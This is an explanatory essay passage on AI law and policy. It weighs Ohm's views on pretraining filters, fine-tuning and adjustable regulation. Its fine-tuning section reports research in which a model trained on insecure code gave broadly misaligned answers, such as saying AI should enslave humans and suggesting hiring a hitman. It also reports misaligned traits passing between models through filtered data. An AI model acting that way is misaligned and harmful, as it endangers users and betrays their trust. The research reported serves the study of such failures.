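Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, dealt with the crudeness that Ohm had criticised in C4 by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and tried to keep it out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights while preserving biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to reach the same poor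 grasp of medical text. When whole documents were deleted instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. However, medicine is easier to define than rudeness, so a classifier that can identify medical text may not be able to identify rude text.

These results also weaken Ohm's reason for preferring fine-tuning to filters, which was that filters can be removed. Research surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest skill can undo the safety fine-tuning too. This matters less when the company keeps the weights private and controls who may fine-tune the model.

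O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would reconcile their findings with those on toxic data. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them lacks that knowledge. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and removing examples of it may only make the model worse at recognising it. The hypothesis fits both sets of experiments. If it is correct, Ohm is right about politeness but wrong about bioweapons, one of his main examples. Developers may also be able to shape tendencies somewhat during pretraining by adding material instead of deleting it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), researchers varied when safety-related data entered pretraining and found benefits from introducing it at the start or a fifth of the way through.

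### Side effects of a narrow correction

Ohm conceded that fine-tuning is imprecise. Fine-tuning a model to stop it defaming people might make it worse at mathematics or slightly more racist, and nobody could predict which. The correction might pass every test and still fail with real users, who would also look for ways around it. Side effects are also hard to detect. When researchers reported that ChatGPT had become worse at some mathematical problems, Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether its ability had declined or only its behaviour had changed.

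The side effects can be much stranger than he expected. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Such answers made up 20 per cent of its responses to eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the GPT-4o rate was only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions.

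The control experiments support Ohm's argument. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which they matched with harmless answers to the same prompts. Models trained on the harmless answers showed almost no misconduct outside the subject of the training. A court would order training on good answers, so the worst of these results are a poor guide to the effects of its order.

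Training on good examples does not guarantee a safe model, though. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers fine-tuned image generators on a collection of attractive pictures that all their judges had rated safe. Every version of the model then produced more unsafe images than before, by about nine percentage points in two of the comparisons. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated lists of numbers, and researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned. Cohen and colleagues propose that agencies examine training data, but this would miss these problems, so agencies would also have to test the model after each round of fine-tuning.

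Engineers may learn to prevent some of this. The persona study identified a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that produced the broad misconduct. When the researchers blocked it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. They tested only one model, so a regulator could not yet rely on the method.

### How well the four stages have lasted

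Ohm worried that lawyers might build rules on a technical distinction that would soon disappear. In slides for a February 2024 talk, *Regulating Generative AI*, he listed "the moving target" as a problem with the whole debate. He therefore proposed in his essay that a distinction belongs in policy if it will last longer than a major law takes to pass, which he estimated at about two years based on the EU's AI Act. He thought the split between pretraining and fine-tuning would last more than one year and less than twenty.

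It has passed that test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still describes data filtering during pretraining, followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But two years is too short a test. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act became law in 2024, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. A distinction written into the first draft would have had to remain valid for more than five years before the Commission could use it to fine those developers.

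The boundary between pretraining and later training has also become harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues ended their pretraining with 50 billion tokens of specially selected material, a phase that many developers call midtraining. Ohm counted everything up to the finished base model as pretraining, but the developer decides when the base model is finished. Beam's developers trained one version for ability and another for safety, then merged them by using both as teachers for a single model. That model generated text and learned from the teachers' guidance on it. A correction made in the safety version reaches the merged model only if the merger preserves it.

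Reinforcement learning has since grown far beyond the small adjustments that the term "fine-tuning" suggests. In July 2025 xAI said that it had run this kind of training for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pretraining to improve the model's reasoning. Ohm wrote that pretraining mostly adds power and fine-tuning mostly directs it, but that division no longer holds when developers use reinforcement learning to add power. The low prices he cited now apply only to small corrections made near the end. His advice to look beyond pretraining is still useful to a judge who needs such a correction, but a legislature could not assume that everything after pretraining is cheap.

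### Regulating uses instead

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that rules should generally target how people use AI and the effects of that use. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and these uses have little in common except technical properties, which are poor guides to harm. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the AI Act, can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to build and cover a harmless climate model.

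Technical rules also invite evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky. A legal duty attached to fine-tuning would similarly tempt developers to move the same work into midtraining and call it part of the base model.

Laws on sexual deepfakes show the difference between the two approaches. As LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them, however the images were made. California's AI Transparency Act instead regulates the technology by requiring developers to make watermarking possible.

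For most of Ohm's examples, the results-based approach seems better. If a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from defaming someone, the company can choose a filter, fine-tuning or both, and it knows its own system better than the judge does. Ohm's account still helps the judge decide whether to believe a company that says the change is impossible or would cost $100 million. The judge can use it this way even if no statute mentions the four stages.

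A law that applies only after a harmful result is a bad way to prevent a pandemic. Wang and Barocas accept technical rules if a rule about uses would be impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. A model with public weights that can provide detailed information about pathogens could meet those conditions, because no company can correct every copy after its release. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a rule for such models should apply to pretraining, the stage that Ohm advised lawmakers to leave mostly alone.

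## Adjustable rules and the cost of complying with them

A rule about how developers train AI models can be out of date before an agency finishes writing it. Ohm, Julie Cohen, Nina-Simone Edwards and Meg Leta Jones examined this problem in an April 2025 paper on policymaking. They write that a US agency takes about four years on average to make a rule by the usual procedure of publishing a proposal, collecting comments and issuing a final version. Digital services, by contrast, change in real time. The four-year figure comes from a 2009 Government Accountability Office report and is an average of only 16 rules, but even the quickest of them took about a year, which is slow compared with a software update. The slowest took nearly 14 years.

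Cohen and colleagues blame much of the delay on companies that use the comment stage to stall, for example by organising many seemingly spontaneous objections or by preparing for a lawsuit. They also think the procedure requires too much of an agency's first attempt at a rule. They want Congress to let agencies act earlier and on less evidence, observe what happens and then adjust the rule. An agency could put off dealing with an industry's objections until a later round produced better information.

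### Seams and friction

To adjust a digital service, an agency needs a point at which it can intervene. In *Governance Seams* (2023), Ohm and Brett Frischmann call such a point a governance seam. It is a boundary that someone deliberately keeps or builds between parts of a system so that outsiders can inspect it or step in, much as a national border gives customs officers a place to check goods. In their July 2026 paper on enforcement, Cohen and colleagues suggest that when a company buys a rival that holds sensitive user data, an agency could make the buyer keep that data separate from its own. Officials could then check what passes between the two datasets, which would be much harder once the data were merged.

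Friction is a delay or limit that serves a public purpose. Ohm wrote about it with Jonathan Frankle in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), and with Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Ashwin Ramaswami in *Fact and Friction* (2023), a study of false news. One example in the 2025 paper is replacing a social media feed's endless scroll with page breaks. Another is delaying trades on a stock exchange, which takes a source of profit from some high-speed traders but makes the market less volatile. Users may dislike friction too, and the paper accepts that regulators should add it only where it serves a stated goal.

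### A cap on reposts

The paper's example of an adjustable rule is a limit on how many times users can repost a message, meant to slow the spread of harmful posts. The agency would choose a starting number and raise or lower it as it learned. Under the present procedure, the agency would have to start again with a new proposal for each change.

Suppose the agency first caps reposts at 1,000. It watches the effect by using the app and reading reports that the platforms have to file. If false rumours reach fewer people but flood warnings also hit the cap, the agency might raise it to 5,000. If users avoid the cap by posting screenshots, lowering it would not help and the agency would need a different rule.

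The agency would also have to decide what the cap limits. If it limits the total reposts of a message, doubling it at most doubles the reposts. If it limits how many times a message can pass from one person to the next, small changes matter much more. When each repost leads to two others, a message that starts with two reposts collects 62 in five rounds and 2,046 in ten. Doubling the cap from five rounds to ten therefore allows 33 times as many reposts, so an agency would need to adjust it in small steps.

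The cap applies to true and false posts alike, which Cohen and colleagues hope would help such rules survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts would still ask whether the cap restricted more speech than necessary, and an agency that had started with a guess would struggle to answer. Running a trial to get better evidence would itself restrict people's speech.

### Licences and recalls

The 2025 paper proposes several other tools. Under continuous adversarial testing, companies would notify regulators before launching or significantly changing certain systems, and government and outside experts would keep trying to make those systems fail, before and after release. A policy sandbox would let an agency test new rules, including stricter ones, in a supervised trial, whereas existing regulatory sandboxes usually relax the rules for companies that want to experiment. Companies would also have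 to register the experiments they run on their users. For some systems, including large language models, Congress could require certification or a licence before release, as it does for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors.

Fourteen months earlier, in the slides for his February 2024 talk on generative AI, Ohm had written that licensing in advance was "not likely to strike the right balance". He reasoned that nobody can know for certain what risks remain in a large general-purpose model, and that most fixes work only some of the time. He preferred a continuous cycle of testing, detecting and fixing, with product recalls like those of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that deals with dangerous household goods.

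If those premises are right, a licence granted on the day of release is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it appears. But they are also a reason not to rely on recalls alone, because a model with unknown risks may do serious harm before anyone finds the fault. A recall also cannot reach copies that other people have downloaded.

The two positions are mostly compatible. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves some medical devices before sale and can also order their makers to repair, replace or refund defective ones. The 2025 paper reserves licences for serious threats, such as those to public health or critical infrastructure, and recommends that checks continue after an agency grants one. The positions conflict over large language models, which were the subject of Ohm's talk and which the paper names as a candidate for licensing. Since the paper is joint work, it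 doesn't show whether Ohm changed his mind or accepted a compromise.

The July 2026 enforcement paper returns to recalls. A company would first propose its own remedy for a harmful product, and the agency could reject the proposal. If the company had no acceptable plan, the agency could take the product off the market. For a language model, the remedy would often be further fine-tuning, which risks side effects.

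### Predictability and the courts

A company that designs its product around a cap of 5,000 reposts can reasonably complain if the agency lowers the cap to 1,000 a few months later. Frequent changes also make a rule harder to challenge, because the disputed number may change before a court decides. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission experiment meant to test different fees on stock exchanges. Cohen and colleagues want Congress to override such decisions by expressly allowing agencies to experiment.

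In 2025 they responded to worries about accountability by saying that no agency should experiment unless Congress has authorised it first. Agencies would publish the criteria for changing a rule and keep records that let an inspector general reconstruct what they had done, and companies could still sue. Congress could make such rules more predictable by setting a range for the number in a rule and a minimum time between changes. They left the details of judicial review for later.

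Cohen and colleagues proposed some adjustable rules in their May 2026 paper on legitimacy. Congress would authorise an agency to monitor a particular threat, such as the effect of social media on mental health, and to choose measurable warning signs. If those signs crossed a threshold, the agency would identify an "impact zone" of companies and activities and require information from them. It could then order design changes or review new products before release. Courts would have to accept the agency's interpretation of the evidence if that interpretation was reasonable and the agency's response was proportionate to the danger.

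Companies could challenge the choice of warning signs, their own inclusion in the impact zone or the demand for information only when they appealed against a later measure. This would stop them from delaying every step in court. But a company wrongly placed in the zone might have to supply information for years, and if the agency never took a further measure, the company could never appeal. The proposal does help with predictability, perhaps by accident, because agencies would wait long enough between reviews to measure a rule's effects.

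Adjustable rules are also easier for a hostile administration to weaken. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used an interpretive rule, a quick alternative to full rulemaking, to bring "buy now, pay later" loans under consumer credit law. It withdrew the rule in 2025 after the presidency changed parties. An agency that disliked a repost cap could raise it until it had no effect.

Another of the project's papers proposes involving affected people at every stage from choosing the problem to enforcement, according to Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project*. This public participation might help an agency find out sooner that its cap was blocking flood warnings. Georgetown Law's *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026) announced a symposium for 18 and 19 September 2026 to discuss the six papers and future directions, but made no new proposals.

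### "Toward Compliance Zero"

Every change to an adjustable rule gives companies more to read, record and report. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) argued that AI will soon do most of this work so cheaply that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Cost would then no longer be a serious objection to new rules.

Ohm defines the burden of compliance narrowly. It includes paperwork, analysis and coordination, even when they take judgment, but not the change in conduct that a rule demands. If a government bans facial recognition, the police may have to dismantle expensive systems and find other ways to investigate crimes, but the burden doesn't include either of these. Under a repost cap, it would include logging reposts and filing reports, but not the advertising revenue a platform lost when posts stopped spreading.

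The definition makes the thesis more plausible but much less important than Ohm's line "Regulatory compliance is now basically free" suggests. A platform fighting a cap on reposts would mostly object to the lost revenue, which free paperwork would not address. Ohm accepts that people would still argue about whether a rule is wise, but when critics complain about the cost of regulation, they often include the cost of changing conduct.

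Part of his evidence concerns legal work in general. He argues that compliance is simpler than most of what lawyers do, noting that US law schools teach it in one-year degrees, while a full law degree takes three years. He also cites experiments in which law students worked faster with AI. But faster work can still be expensive if a person has to check it. On the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed start-ups that spend around $55,000 a month and may pay outside lawyers about $5,000 to update a privacy policy. If checking makes up a fifth of that bill, free AI would save a small company a lot but still leave it $1,000 to pay.

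Ohm's main example is the EU's AI Act, which is as long as a novel but which a language model can summarise in seconds. Companies must document the intended purpose, design and data of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and write instructions for users. Ohm claims that AI can automate every such duty "partially or entirely". This claim is easy to meet because it covers duties that AI can only partly automate. A model can turn an engineer's notes into a good report, but if nobody recorded why the team chose a dataset, someone has to supply the reason or the model has to make one up. An invented reason would defeat the document's purpose of letting officials assess the system.

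The Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its duty to train staff began to apply in February 2025, six months before its duties on developers of general-purpose models. Most of Ohm's examples come from the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were late. AI can't remove that obstacle by writing documents faster, because companies first need to know what the documents must show.

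### The LAION case

Ohm's most specific evidence is a German copyright case about LAION, a non-profit association that compiled a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Developers have used the list to train image generators. LAION downloaded the images to check that they matched their captions. One was by the photographer Robert Kneschke and came from a stock-photo agency's website. EU law allows such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

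In September 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that such terms could be machine-readable because AI can now understand them. Ohm took this as a sign that courts will expect companies to use AI for compliance work that once needed a human reader. However, the remark did not decide the case. According to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), Kneschke lost because a separate exception for scientific research covered LAION's copying, and the court expressly left open whether the general exception applied.

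On 10 December 2025, three months after Ohm published his essay, the Hamburg appeal court upheld the result but disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. It held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to exclude the work automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown this was possible in the second half of 2021, the period the court considered. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) points out that the ruling is little evidence about today's models, and expresses doubt that a court would reach the same conclusion about copying in 2025. Ohm has therefore lost the precedent he relied on, though the ruling doesn't refute his prediction.

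The appeal court did not need to discuss opt-outs either. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* explains that owners cannot opt out of the research exception, so the court could have ruled on that exception alone. dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its decision. The Federal Court could also rule only on the research exception and leave the meaning of "machine-readable" unsettled.

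LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and classify an opt-out without mistakes. At LAION's scale, misreading the terms for even 1 per cent of the images would affect 58.5 million of them. Standard wording would make the task easier, but agreeing on it is slow. Open Future reported in December 2025 that the latest draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, defined only two terms, and neither was close to agreement.

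### Work that AI cannot take over

Ohm allows three exceptions. AI cannot fully automate compliance with a rule that requires people to deal with one another, such as through board review or public consultation. It also struggles with ambiguous rules. And running AI agents costs money and uses energy, so compliance will never be completely free.

These exceptions cover much of what he and his co-authors propose elsewhere. Adversarial testing needs human experts, and a policy sandbox begins by inviting comments. In their July 2026 paper, they also propose requiring all but the smallest companies to keep "diff maps", records of how managers' policies become code and where the two differ, and to update them whenever internal operations change. Ten months after Ohm called compliance basically free, they conceded in the paper that accurate maps would often be "complicated and expensive".

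AI could probably draft a diff map cheaply. But making the map should also help companies notice problems early, according to the paper, and they will notice fewer if nobody reads what the AI writes. Ohm makes a similar point in his essay when he warns that cheap compliance could lead to rules too complex for people to understand, and calls for regulation that keeps some friction.

Ohm's reply to sceptics is less convincing. He writes that if AI is too unreliable for simple compliance work, governments must regulate it to prevent the harm its errors will cause. That may be true, but compliance would then remain expensive, and the cost objection would still apply to tax and climate rules as well as to AI rules. He also overlooks the possibility that AI does the work well enough for companies to rely on it but still makes occasional serious mistakes. AI has improved so much since he wrote that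 this now seems more likely than general failure. Penalties for one false statement could then cancel out what a company saved by using AI to write its reports.

Lawmakers would need error rates and companies' compliance costs from before and after automation to judge how likely that is, and Ohm's essay includes neither. He cites reports that Meta plans to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, but that figure doesn't show how much Meta will save or whether the assessments will be right.

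Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas credit Ohm's essay and make a more cautious version of his argument. They expect AI to write transparency reports, test other AI systems and report incidents. O'Keefe gives two examples of duties that would be hard to automate: having people try to make a model misbehave, and waiting six months before releasing its weights. He sees some reason for lawmakers to prefer rules that AI can carry out. That preference could be dangerous if it led them to drop human testing because it was expensive.

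Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed them, objected that companies might train their systems to satisfy the wording of a rule while missing its purpose. Frazier replied that companies would carry on as before while AI did the reporting, so they would have no incentive to change their behaviour. But a company that can avoid a fine by producing a good report has an incentive to make the report look good.

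O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a new rule takes effect only once there are cheap tools for complying with it. This is safer than Ohm's approach, because a legislature would not have to assume that costs will fall. But companies that dislike a rule would have a reason not to build the tools, so the government might have to pay for them.
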